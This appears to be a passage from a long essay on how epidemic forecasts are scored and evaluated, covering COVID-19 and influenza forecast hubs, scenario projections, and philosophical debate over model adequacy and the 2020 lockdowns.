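If 120 of 200 intervals with a stated probability of 95% contain the outcome, the coverage is 60% and the intervals are too narrow.

Coverage can mislead. A forecaster could reach exactly 95% coverage by giving an interval from zero to the whole population 19 times out of 20 and one that is sure to miss the other time. Average coverage over a whole season can also look good if the intervals are too wide in quiet weeks and miss every surge. If intervals for 50 states all miss the same wave, that is closer to one failure than to 50.

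### The weighted interval score

Hubs therefore also use a score that rewards narrow intervals but penalises misses. The usual one is the weighted interval score (WIS), which Johannes Bracher and collaborators proposed for epidemic forecasts in 2021. Lower is better:

WIS = [½·|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2 × width_k + miss_k)] / (K + ½)

Here y is the outcome, m is the forecast median and K is the number of intervals. Interval k has a stated probability of 1 − α_k, and miss_k is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the outcome lies inside. The factor α_k/2 is 0.25 for a 50% interval and 0.025 for a 95% interval, so the width of a 95% interval adds little to the score, but the distance by which it misses the outcome counts in full.

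Suppose hospitals admitted 1,000 patients last week. Two forecasters expect 1,200 next week, but one is much surer than the other. A third repeats last week's number.

| Forecast | Median | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS if 1,220 are admitted | WIS if 1,600 are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1,200 | 1,150–1,250 | 1,050–1,350 | 17 | 333 |
| Cautious | 1,200 | 1,050–1,350 | 750–1,650 | 43 | 219 |
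| No change | 1,000 | 900–1,100 | 700–1,300 | 118 | 466 |

The score is 333 when the outcome is 1,600 patients. The median misses by 400, which adds 200. The 50% interval adds 25 for its width and 350 for the miss, and the 95% interval adds 7.5 for its width and 250 for the miss. The total is 832.5, which is divided by 2.5 to give 333.

A score of 333 means little by itself, so evaluators divide it by the score of a naive baseline. In the covid-19 hub, the baseline's median was the latest weekly count, and its intervals were based on the size of past forecast errors. A relative score below 1 means the forecast beat the baseline. The confident forecaster scores 0.14 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, and the cautious one scores 0.36 and 0.47. If each outcome happens once, the cautious forecaster does better overall, with a combined relative score of 0.45 against 0.60, although both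 had the same median.

The weighted interval score (WIS) is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, so large states and peak weeks dominate an average. Some evaluators reduce this effect by taking logarithms of the forecasts and observations before scoring. Teams also skip weeks and may submit forecasts mainly for the easy ones, so the COVID-19 evaluators adjusted the relative scores for missing forecasts.

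### Covid-19 cases in the United States

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly reported cases, which 24 teams made between August 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. These provide less evidence than 9.7 million independent forecasts would, because about 97% were for single counties, only 5,136 were for the whole country, and all of them cover the same few waves.

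The hub's ensemble took the median of the teams' values at each quantile. If five teams put the upper end of their 95% intervals at 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,500 and 4,000 cases, the ensemble's upper end would be 1,100. Taking the median protects the ensemble from one team's mistake, but it discards the warning if the team at 4,000 is right.

The ensemble was one of only two entries that did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. The other, LNQ-ens1, also combined several models and scored better, but its team stopped submitting in June 2021, so its record leaves out the Delta and Omicron waves. Most single models did poorly. Only seven of 22 beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the nation. The abstract's statement that most forecasts outperformed the baseline is therefore too generous.

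Nearly all the intervals were too narrow. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the outcomes at any geographical scale. One entry's 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of the outcomes, and only LNQ-ens1's contained at least 90% at every scale.

The forecasts failed when people most needed them. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of reported case counts. In November 2020, even the ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week contained fewer than half. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals in most places at every forecast horizon. CDC then stopped publishing case forecasts.

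Most teams forecast too few cases while the epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. Forecasts of an increase were most common at the peak, when growth was about to end. The baseline, which never forecasts a change, beat most teams in both phases because its intervals were wider.

Cases are hard to forecast partly because they are among the earliest signs of infection, so forecasters have little earlier data to go on. Deaths are easier because reported cases give a few weeks' warning, and in the same hub most teams' death forecasts beat the baseline. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found a similar pattern among 13 teams in autumn 2020. Several models beat the baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only at shorter horizons. The organisers had registered their evaluation plan before the first forecast, so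 they could not choose a flattering measure afterwards.

Adding behaviour to a model does not help much if nobody can predict how people will behave. Of the 26 US models, only three assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period, and only one of them beat the baseline at both the state and the national level.

### Ensembles since the pandemic

*The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Funk, November 2026) used the archive of the European covid-19 hub to study how organisers should build an ensemble. Adding more models made the ensemble more accurate and more stable. Choosing the models with the best past scores gave no particular advantage, and variety among the models had no clear effect. The practical advice is to recruit a moderate number of teams instead of trying to pick the best ones.

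The result on selection agrees with the US finding that an ensemble weighted by past performance did not beat the plain median. A model that did well while cases were falling may do badly once they rise. The result on variety is more surprising, because errors should cancel better between models that differ. Perhaps different models still make the same error at a turning point because they all use the same recent counts.

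In *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, Schienle (2026) evaluated eight models that forecast severe hospital cases and visits to general practitioners. The prediction intervals contained the outcomes about as often as they should, and most models beat the simple benchmarks. But many models forecast curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe hospital cases, they forecast a downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February. The ensemble was among the best entries but did not consistently beat the single models, although earlier forecasting hubs had led people to expect that it would.

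The German forecasts show that a model can have good average coverage and still miss the peak, because only a few weeks of a season lie near it. A hospital manager deciding when to cancel routine operations cares mostly about those few weeks.

Influenza forecasters have the longest record. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) found that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers 39 models that forecast weekly hospital admissions from November 2025 to May 2026. The ensemble ranked seventh and was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. But its 50% and 95% intervals missed the national rise in late December and the fall in mid-January, before and after a peak of more than 40,000 weekly admissions.

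Even in seventh place, the ensemble can be a good choice, because a health department choosing a forecast in October doesn't know which six models will do better. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, analysed ten earlier seasons and found the ensemble among the top performers in every one, while the ranking of the individual models changed from year to year. Teams that had taken part for more years also tended to forecast better, perhaps because they learned from experience or because weaker teams dropped out.

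### Why the intervals are too narrow

One easily corrected cause is that many models assume Poisson scatter, in which the variance of a count equals its mean. Real counts are usually overdispersed, meaning they vary more than this, because some people infect many others and reporting is incomplete.

*Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* gives a formula for the damage. If the real variance is φ times the Poisson variance, an interval for R with a stated probability of 1 − α contains the true value with a probability of only

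1 − 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(α/2) / √φ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 95% interval this is 67% if φ is 4 and 46% if φ is 10. The same arithmetic applies to a forecast of next week's count if the forecaster knows the expected count and allows only for Poisson noise around it.

A model can allow for overdispersion in transmission, in case reporting, or in both. *Fitting mechanistic epidemic models to data* found that models with neither had low coverage, but that allowing for just one was usually enough for reliable R0 estimates and short-term forecasts. The negative binomial distribution, which Knock's team also used for the English epidemic, worked particularly well.

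Correcting for overdispersion matters most early in an outbreak, when modellers have few counts and each chance cluster has a large effect. In *Real-time forecasting the trajectory of monkeypox outbreaks*, on the 2022 mpox epidemic, the 95% intervals for Canada, France, England and Germany contained 25% to 75% of the outcomes in the early forecasts and all of them in the later ones. Overdispersion probably explains only part of this difference, since cases were declining during the later forecasts, which made them easier to predict.

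Widening a forecast's interval to allow for reporting noise does not correct a wrong trend. If a new variant doubles cases every three days while the model projects slow growth, cases will still fall outside the interval by the second or third week. Forecasters can guard against this only by allowing for changes in the growth rate.

*Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* describes a method that compares recent counts with a library of artificial epidemic curves and bases its forecast on what happened next in the closest ones. On US covid-19 data, its prediction intervals contained the observed counts about as often as stated, though slightly less often for intervals of 80% and wider. The test used each week's data as they stood at the time, but the researchers ran it after the pandemic, when they already knew what kinds of surge had occurred.

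### Judging projections whose assumptions did not come true

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked for projections three to twelve months ahead. Because nobody could forecast vaccination or new variants that far in advance, its organisers specified assumptions about them. A typical round had four scenarios, one for each combination of a low or high value of two uncertain quantities, such as vaccine uptake and a variant's transmissibility.

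Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared the scenarios' assumptions with what happened. In 14 of the 19 cases they could evaluate, the real value lay between the low and high assumed values for most of the period. The main problem was that variants not included in any scenario became dominant in seven of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks after the round started. The teams needed about five weeks to produce each round, which used up part of that time.

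To score the projections, they dropped the weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant and kept the scenarios closest to what happened. That left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week. The table compares the ensemble with the typical single model, a no-change baseline, and forecasts that the covid-19 forecast hub made only four weeks ahead.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
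|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, typical single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, ensemble | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Ensemble's WIS relative to no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's WIS relative to the four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The ensemble clearly beat the no-change baseline. It did worse than the four-week forecasts, but for most of the period those forecasts used data that were months newer.

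The scenario hub also combined its models differently from the forecast hub, by averaging their probabilities after removing the most extreme values. Suppose one model puts next winter's peak at 100 to 200 admissions a day and another at 400 to 500. Averaging the ends of the intervals gives 250 to 350, a range that neither model supports. Averaging the probabilities keeps both ranges, so the combined interval runs from about 100 to 500. The hub's method scored better than the alternatives Howerton and colleagues tried, and it helps explain how models with 40% coverage produced an ensemble with nearly 80%.

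Even in the selected weeks, the ensemble was poor at predicting change. Its median correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It predicted only 24% of the increases.

Good assumptions did not guarantee good projections. In the rounds about the Delta variant, the scenarios assumed a sound range for its transmissibility, but the projections were the worst of any period. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than the models assumed and that people changed their behaviour. In the first Omicron rounds, both the assumptions and the projections were good. Modellers had early data from South Africa, and Omicron evaded immunity so well that differences between places mattered less.

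There is a difficulty with this way of scoring, which Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, set out in an equation. When a projection differs from what happened,

observed difference = model's own error + effect of the wrong assumption

The model's own error is the difference between its projection and what would have happened if its assumption had come true. Suppose a model projects 8,000 hospital admissions if half the population is vaccinated. Only 40% get the vaccine, and there are 8,000 admissions. The projection looks perfect, but if half had been vaccinated, there might have been only 6,000 admissions. In that case the model's error is +2,000 and the effect of the wrong assumption is −2,000, so they cancel.

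Howerton and Lessler compare three ways to estimate the model's own error:

- Score only the scenarios that came close to reality, and treat the remaining gap in the assumptions as harmless.
- Rerun the model with the vaccination rate that really occurred in each state, calculate the error there, and fit a curve that shows how the error changes with vaccination. The curve gives the error at the assumed rate.
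- Use the real data from all the states to estimate how admissions depend on vaccination, predict what each state would have seen at the assumed rate, and compare the projection with that.

They tested all three methods on simulated epidemics in 50 places, where the scenarios assumed 30% and 50% vaccination and the actual rates fell in between. Scoring only the nearest scenario gave systematically biased errors. Across 20 combinations of model and scenario, rerunning the models recovered the true distribution of errors in 14, and estimating the outcomes from observed data did so in 10. These conditions were favorable, because the data were perfect and the models had nearly the right equations. Howerton and Lessler generally prefer to estimate the outcomes from data, and recommend scoring the nearest scenarios only if nothing else is possible.

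The 2023 evaluation used that last-resort method, so its figures for coverage and WIS mix the two kinds of error. Howerton and colleagues had seen signs of this. The selected weeks should have scored best if the selected scenarios were the realistic ones and the models were sound, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons.

The better methods need many places that differ in the factor the model makes an assumption about, as American states did in their vaccination rates. England announced one lockdown for all its regions on the same date, so neither method could settle the dispute over the 23,000 deaths.

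A forecast of a total can also be right when the forecasts of its parts are wrong. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the overall winter peak fell within the range expected the previous August, although the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected.

The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo will soon provide another test. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* used three growth curves to project total cases by 14 January 2027, starting from 2,073 cases in July 2026. Two curves that level off gave 2,435 and 3,508, and continued growth at the recent pace gave 10,839. The 95% range for the lowest projection was 2,182 to 2,722, which excludes the next projection of 3,508. The choice of curve therefore matters far more than the uncertainty calculated within each. The paper presents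 these figures as planning scenarios and cautions that they rest on cumulative counts, whose errors are not independent.

### Do mechanistic models beat statistical ones?

A mechanistic model represents how infection spreads, while a statistical one extends patterns in the data. Mechanistic models have shown no consistent advantage in forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Hines and colleagues found that statistical models generally did better than both mechanistic and machine-learning ones in older influenza seasons, when the target was the share of patients with influenza-like illness. For hospital admissions since 2021, no type was consistently better. An earlier multi-season comparison, summarised in ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models*, also found no substantial difference between mechanistic and statistical models. Most models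 of either kind beat the historical average one and two weeks ahead, but fewer did at three and four weeks.

We would expect this if a short forecast depends mainly on the current growth rate, which both kinds of model can estimate. *Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* tested this directly on eight influenza seasons in North Carolina, trying several ways to improve a hybrid model's four-week forecasts of admissions. Learning from past seasons improved accuracy by 22.4%, and adding data on emergency visits improved it by a further 5.3%. Representing several influenza subtypes and immunity from earlier seasons improved it little or not at all. A simplified version of the model ranked among the top ensemble entries in the live 2025–26 challenge.

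Models with few parameters can also forecast poorly. *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (2026) describes a mechanistic model of influenza admissions with two fitted parameters. The model followed the trend in some cases, missed the start of the epidemic in others, and generally gave intervals that were too narrow.

Modelling how a disease spreads does help when the mechanism will change the curve within the forecast period and recent data do not yet show the change. Mpox in 2022 spread largely through sexual networks in which a few people have very many partners. Those people tend to catch the virus early, so the reproduction number falls sooner than a model with even mixing predicts. Funk (2026), in *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes*, compared five kinds of model on simulated epidemics and on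 data from London, New York, San Francisco, Madrid and Barcelona. Models that added this early fall to a simple transmission equation, without simulating the whole network, consistently beat the alternatives, including random walks.

There is less evidence about forecasts several months ahead. The scenario hub's ensemble beat the no-change baseline, but that baseline is easy to beat over half a year, and nobody submitted a good statistical model that used the same scenarios. *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology* reviews one mechanistic model's projections for the United Kingdom. The model's earlier projections of covid-19 deaths were too low by a factor of two, while those for the year to October 2024 were within 20%. The epidemic was much steadier by then, so the later accuracy is weak evidence for the model without a comparison to a forecast that simply repeats the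 previous year's deaths.

### Learned models with very many parameters

Machine-learning models can have millions of parameters, far more than CovidSim, and some have forecast well. The best covid-19 case forecaster in the American hub, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models. Its team set the weights by hand each week based on the previous week's results, so Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its performance came from the models, the data or the people adjusting the weights. Influenza forecasters have seen no lasting advantage from machine learning in the ten seasons to 2025.

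Newer models learn from large collections of time series before they see the epidemic they forecast. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares one such model with the ensemble of RespiCast, the European hub for respiratory diseases. Without training on the task, Chronos-2 beat the ensemble at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections, and it improved further when it forecast several countries together. This is a strong result because ensembles are hard to beat, but it comes from a benchmark on the hub's data, and live submissions over several seasons would be a harder test.

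Another approach trains a neural network to fit the data while satisfying the equations of an epidemic model. On simulated epidemics, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* found that this gave a central estimate of R0 closer to the true value than the mechanistic model's. The comparison tested fitting rather than forecasting, and the simulated epidemics followed known equations.

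The number of parameters in Chronos-2 does not cause the identifiability problem that affects epidemic models, because the parameters were fixed beforehand, not estimated from one country's few dozen weekly counts. They do not represent anything in the epidemic, so a forecaster can't read an infectious period from them or change one to see what would happen if schools closed.

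## What an uncertain model can still be used for

Forecast hubs test models on predictions that can later be checked, such as how many patients hospitals will admit next week. Governments also have to choose between two measures when they can try only one, and no later observation will show what the other would have done. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how far a match with data justifies relying on a model for such choices.

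### What a match with data can prove

The best-known sceptical argument comes from the earth sciences, where regulators used computer models to judge whether buried nuclear waste would stay in place. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can verify such a model, which would mean showing that it is true:

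1. People can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result.
2. Natural systems are open. Modellers know the inputs only in part, and even the data depend on assumptions about how people collected them.
3. Different models can produce the same output, and errors in two assumptions can cancel without anyone noticing.
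4. A match between a model's output and the data therefore cannot show that the model is true.

Concluding that an R0 value is correct because it reproduces the observed cases is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Suppose a friend promises to stay at home if it rains. Finding the friend at home does not prove that it is raining, because the friend may have stayed in for another reason. Similarly, an R0 of 3 would produce the city's early cases, but so would an R0 of 2 or 1.5.

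Oreskes and colleagues write that a model usually does badly when tested on held-out data, so the modellers adjust its parameters again. The held-out data then become part of the fit, and the paper calls the resulting match "forced empirical adequacy". It also cites a review of five models whose predictions researchers had later checked, none of which had predicted the future accurately.

An epidemic model that cannot be verified can still be confirmed to some degree. Successful predictions make it more probable that the model is sound, and varied successes count for more than repeated ones. By this standard, matching one blood survey that the modellers had not used would support the model more than another month of good case forecasts would.

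Oreskes and colleagues' argument is sound, but as they acknowledge, it applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it can't help a hospital manager decide whether to trust next week's forecast. They think models are mainly useful for guiding further research and challenging accepted ideas, which is little help to a government that must act before the research is finished.

### Adequacy for a purpose

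The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that modellers should test whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, rather than try to confirm the model as a whole. She points out that they usually know from the start that the whole model is false, because they simplified it on purpose. If a match with data increases people's confidence in the model generally, they will also trust the outputs that the simplifications have made wrong.

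In Parker's definition, a model is adequate for a type of use if the people who use it that way are very likely to achieve their purpose. For example, a storm surge model is adequate for warning of dangerous surges if forecasters who use it are very likely to predict correctly whether a surge will exceed a dangerous height in the next 48 hours. Adequacy depends on the users, their methods and the circumstances as well as on the model's accuracy. A model with very accurate equations can be inadequate for explanation if they are too complex for its users to follow.

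A model can be adequate for one purpose and not for another. In *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference abstract, Parker describes climate scientists who gave some models less weight when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other variables. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, compare models with subway maps. Passengers don't mind if the distances are wrong, but a map that showed two nearby stations as one would mislead them about where to change trains. An epidemic model may be good enough for estimating a national total even if it leaves out geography, but perhaps not if it leaves out care homes.

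Parker distinguishes direct tests, in which evaluators check a sample of the uses they care about, from indirect tests, in which they check how the model performs in other situations. Forecast hubs test short-term forecasts directly. The estimate of how many deaths an earlier English lockdown would have prevented can only be tested indirectly, so someone must judge how much the test situation differs from the one in question.

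Parker admits that philosophers still need to work out how to combine such evidence into a verdict. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who produce data are separate from those who use them. Wallis's example is from research on microbes, but the English estimate had a similar problem because the inquiry's summary did not make clear which measures the modellers had moved.

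### When a model can rank policies

Defenders of uncertain models often say that a model can rank policies even when it cannot predict numbers. This is a claim about adequacy for a narrower purpose, and it is true under a condition that modellers can check. Let θ stand for the uncertain parameters, and compare the deaths under policies A and B:

D(θ) = deaths under A − deaths under B

If D is negative for every plausible θ, A is better whatever the true values are. This holds even if both totals are very uncertain, because only the sign of D matters. Errors that affect both policies in the same way cancel. For example, a fatality rate that is three times too high triples both totals but doesn't change their order.

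The city's early cases fit an R0 of 3, 2 or 1.5. The table shows how many infectious people would be in the community after 30 days of each policy, as a multiple of today's number. It does not account for the slowdown in spread as people become immune.

| Policy | R0 = 3 | R0 = 2 | R0 = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut transmission by 20% | 67 | 37 | 11 |
| Cut transmission by 40% | 11 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
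| Find and isolate 15% of infectious people every day | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Both measures at half strength (20% cut, 7.5% isolated) | 7.0 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The modeller cannot say whether a 40% cut would lead to an elevenfold rise or a 70% fall. But the 40% cut does better than the 20% cut in every column, because the unknown γ is the same under both policies and cancels when their growth rates are subtracted. The remaining difference is 0.2β, which is always positive.

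Whether the 40% cut or the isolation programme slows the epidemic more depends on β. The growth rate is 0.6β − γ under the cut and β − γ − 0.15 under isolation, so the rate under isolation is higher by 0.4β − 0.15. Again γ cancels, but isolation is better only if β is below 0.375, which in this city means that people stay infectious for more than about 5.7 days. A clinical study of the infectious period could settle the matter, but more early case counts would not. Using the model to find which measurement would decide the question is the heuristic use that Oreskes and colleagues had in mind.

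The example also assumes the strength of each measure is known. If the 40% cut turned out to be only 30%, isolation would be the better policy at R0 = 2 as well. Errors in these strengths don't cancel when measures are compared, because each measure has its own error. In March 2020 modellers were mostly guessing how well people would comply with each measure, so comparisons between different kinds of measure were the least reliable.

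Comparing a package of measures with a larger version of the same package is usually safer, but it can also fail. In Report 9, whether adding school closures raised or lowered projected deaths depended on what the government did afterwards, which isn't a disease parameter.

There is little direct evidence that models rank policies correctly in practice. Parker discusses a Dutch study in which Marjolijn Haasnoot and collaborators judged their model of the Rhine delta adequate for screening and ranking water policies up to 2100. They checked whether the model correctly showed when key lakes had passed damaging water levels in past years, and asked experts whether stronger dikes reduced the simulated flood damage by a plausible amount. Such checks can catch an absurd result, but they only weakly support a ranking that the experts did not already expect. Nobody could compare the ranking with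 what happened, because at most one of the possible futures will occur.

### Choosing when the ranking is uncertain

If the best policy changes within the plausible range, a government can look for one that does acceptably across all of it. Suppose the city's hospitals could cope with at most an eightfold rise over the month. The 40% cut fails if R0 is 3, while isolation and the half-strength mixture pass in all three cases. The mixture is never the best policy, but it does better than isolation in two of the cases. If the hospitals could cope with only a fivefold rise, only isolation would pass.

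Other rules can lead to other policies. A government that wants the mildest worst case would choose isolation, which never exceeds 4.5. It could instead minimise the largest regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same column. The largest regret is 6.5 for the 40% cut, 4.2 for isolation and 2.5 for the mixture, so under this rule it would choose the mixture.

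None of these rules needs a probability for each value of R0. This is useful when nobody can defend such probabilities, but it wastes information when the evidence makes one value very unlikely. Choosing a rule also requires a judgement about which failure would be worst, and that judgement cannot be derived from a model of infections.

All the rules depend on considering a wide enough range of parameter values. If the city's modeller had tested only R0 values up to 2, the 40% cut would have looked both safe and best. Report 9 examined R0 values from 2.0 to 2.6, but later fits to British deaths gave 3.0 to 3.5.

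*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) asks modellers to vary everything uncertain at the same time, including the equations, and to publish the resulting range. It criticises how the estimate of 510,000 British deaths without countermeasures circulated as a single number, although Report 9's own limited analysis gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. That range reflects uncertainty in only one parameter, and including uncertainty in the fatality rate would make it much wider.

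Even a complete range can be hard to use if modellers publish only its two ends, because ministers can quote whichever figure supports what they already want to do. Reporting how each policy does across the range, as in the table above, is more useful because it shows whether the uncertainty affects the decision.

### What simple and detailed models let people check

Saltelli and colleagues also warn against adding complexity for its own sake. Their extreme example is a model for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters. One key variable, the time water takes to seep down to the repository, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, which made the model's size irrelevant. They say predictions typically become less accurate as models include more phenomena, because each new parameter adds uncertainty.

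Leaving a parameter out of a model doesn't remove the uncertainty about it, because the simpler model still assumes a value, often zero. The SIR model assumes a latent period of zero, which in the earlier example led to an estimated R0 of 1.7 instead of 2.5. Detail harms a forecast when the data cannot determine it, but it can help when it describes something that is about to change the epidemic curve, as detail about sexual networks did for mpox.

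It is better to compare the models by what each lets people check. Anyone with a spreadsheet can rerun a simple compartmental model, change each input and see which ones matter. But its inputs may be hard to compare with real-world measurements. If a modeller represents household quarantine as a 20% cut in the transmission rate β, no survey can measure that 20% directly.

Detailed models can be checked in more ways than simple ones. If a modeller assumes that half of households comply with quarantine for 14 days, a survey can test that assumption within weeks. Detailed models also produce more results to compare with data, such as patients' ages or where people catch the virus. These results may reveal errors that a national death count would hide.

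The drawback is that results become hard to explain. Iranzo and Pérez-González warn that in realistic individual-based models it may be impossible to identify the processes behind an outcome. But Ackland's group explained the surprising school-closure result by breaking the deaths down by age. Long running times are often a more practical obstacle. Saltelli complained to the Open University of Catalonia (UOC, 2020) that modellers build models so big and slow that nobody can study their properties.

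Modellers of large simulations may rely on weak checks. Hoertel's team, which modelled the end of the first French lockdown, varied each parameter separately by 20% in either direction. That test misses interactions between parameters, and 20% is a narrow range for inputs such as how often people meet friends, for which the team had no data.

Gelens and colleagues note that a model with many components can be well understood if a few measured parameters control it. They also recommend comparing simpler and more detailed models of the same system. If a simple and a detailed epidemic model rank two policies the same way, the detail probably isn't responsible for the ranking. If they disagree, the modeller knows which assumptions to examine. Agreement is weaker evidence when both models take the same doubtful value from one study.

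Some evidence from the pandemic favours using several methods. Durham University's *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* describes work by Pieter Streicher and Alex Broadbent comparing the British government's scientific advisers, who concentrated on mechanistic models, with a South African consortium that combined several methods. The consortium had far less money but did much better in the Omicron wave. A comparison of two groups in one wave cannot show that the choice of methods made the difference.

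### Were governments justified in acting on the models of 2020?

The sharpest philosophical criticism of the first lockdowns appeared while many were still in force. Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020), in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, argue as follows:

1. A state may restrict basic liberties only if it has good evidence that the restriction is justified, just as it may imprison people only on good evidence of guilt.
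2. In spring 2020 governments relied on poor data and flawed models, and had no good evidence that lockdowns worked.
3. Governments therefore failed in their duty, both when they imposed lockdowns and when they continued them.

The conclusion is about the governments' reasons for imposing lockdowns. The paper accepts that lockdowns can be justified in theory, and it doesn't argue that milder measures would have been better.

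Van Basshuysen and White's *Were Lockdowns Justified?* (2021) replies mainly to the factual claims in the critics' second premise. The critics had cited the World Health Organization's figure of 3.4% as evidence that early fatality estimates were far too high. That figure was the share of reported cases who died, whereas Report 9 used 0.9% of all infections, which later research supported. The critics had also accused epidemiologists of habitually overestimating danger, citing a prediction by Ferguson's group of 136,000 deaths from the human form of mad cow disease. The group had given a range of 63 to 136,000 cases, and fewer than 200 people died.

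Van Basshuysen and White's defence of Report 9's intensive-care projection is less convincing. They chose the scenario closest to what the government did, with an R0 of 2.4 and restrictions starting after about 300 new intensive-care cases in a week. It projected a peak of 4,000 beds, and about 3,900 were occupied in England alone in April 2020. They call this remarkably accurate, but note that a scenario with an R0 of 2.2 and an earlier start to restrictions projected a peak of only 1,600 beds.

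The same model did badly on deaths. With all four measures in force, Report 9 projected at most 48,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years, but England alone had passed that number by July 2020. The virus probably spread faster than the model assumed, while the lockdown went further than the four measures. Those errors would push the demand for beds in opposite directions, so the match may come from their cancelling unnoticed, as Oreskes and colleagues described.

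Van Basshuysen and White list a dozen studies that found lockdowns had an effect. This answers the claim that no evidence existed when the critics wrote in May, but it doesn't show what governments knew in March, because the earliest studies they describe as available date from about early May. The critics later said that their argument had been misunderstood. In *The epistemic duties of philosophers* (2021), van Basshuysen and White answered that they had never defended lockdowns and had only corrected the facts.

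*Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad* (2022), by Robert Northcott, another philosopher, argues that causes in an epidemic do not work the same way in every place and time, so modellers cannot build one master model and apply it everywhere. Report 9 failed, in Northcott's view, because it assumed that they do. Northcott's example of success is a December 2020 paper, also from Imperial College, in which modellers studied one particular case closely to estimate how easily the Alpha variant spread.

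The objection is strong against Report 9's detailed projections, which relied on guesses about how British people would respond to untried measures. It is weaker against the estimate for an unchecked epidemic, which needs little more than a fatality rate and the share of people infected. The modelling in the Alpha paper was also easier than predicting the effect of a first British lockdown, because the variant was already spreading and the modellers could measure it.

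The strongest case for acting on a poor model is the harm that waiting can do. If infections grow exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per day, a two-week delay multiplies them by about 16. A government can lift an unnecessary restriction, but it cannot reverse deaths. Waiting also relies on a model, even if an unwritten one, because it assumes that the epidemic will stay manageable. Better evidence was not coming soon either, since randomised trials can hardly test border closures. Van Basshuysen and White cite the philosopher Tom Sorell, who argues that emergencies rule out the usual standard of evidence because there is no time to meet it.

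The case for cutting contacts quickly needs only the conclusion that an unchecked epidemic would overwhelm hospitals. That conclusion held across the plausible range of parameter values, so the case doesn't depend on an accurate model. The same conclusion gives much weaker support to any particular package of measures or length of lockdown.

The strongest objection to this reasoning is that it can justify almost anything. Early in any outbreak, the top of an honest range will be alarming, as the 136,000 cases were. If an alarming possibility and a shortage of time are enough to justify severe measures, governments will impose them against many threats that turn out to be small. The models also include only some of the consequences. Report 9 estimated deaths and demand for hospital beds but not lost schooling, unemployment or mental illness, which makes those harms easy to ignore.

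Restrictions are also harder to review than their defenders suggest. If infections fall during a lockdown, the lockdown may have worked, or voluntary caution might have been enough without it. This is why the dispute over whether English infections were already falling before 23 March has lasted for years. So even a government that promises to lift unnecessary measures may never find out which ones are unnecessary.

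The argument from urgency is convincing for the first few weeks, when delay would have done the most harm and the case for acting did not depend on the doubtful parameters. It gets weaker with every week in which a government could have collected better evidence. The critics' objection is therefore stronger against continuing lockdowns than against introducing them. It also applies to the weeks before lockdown, when England could have begun the random testing it started only in late April.
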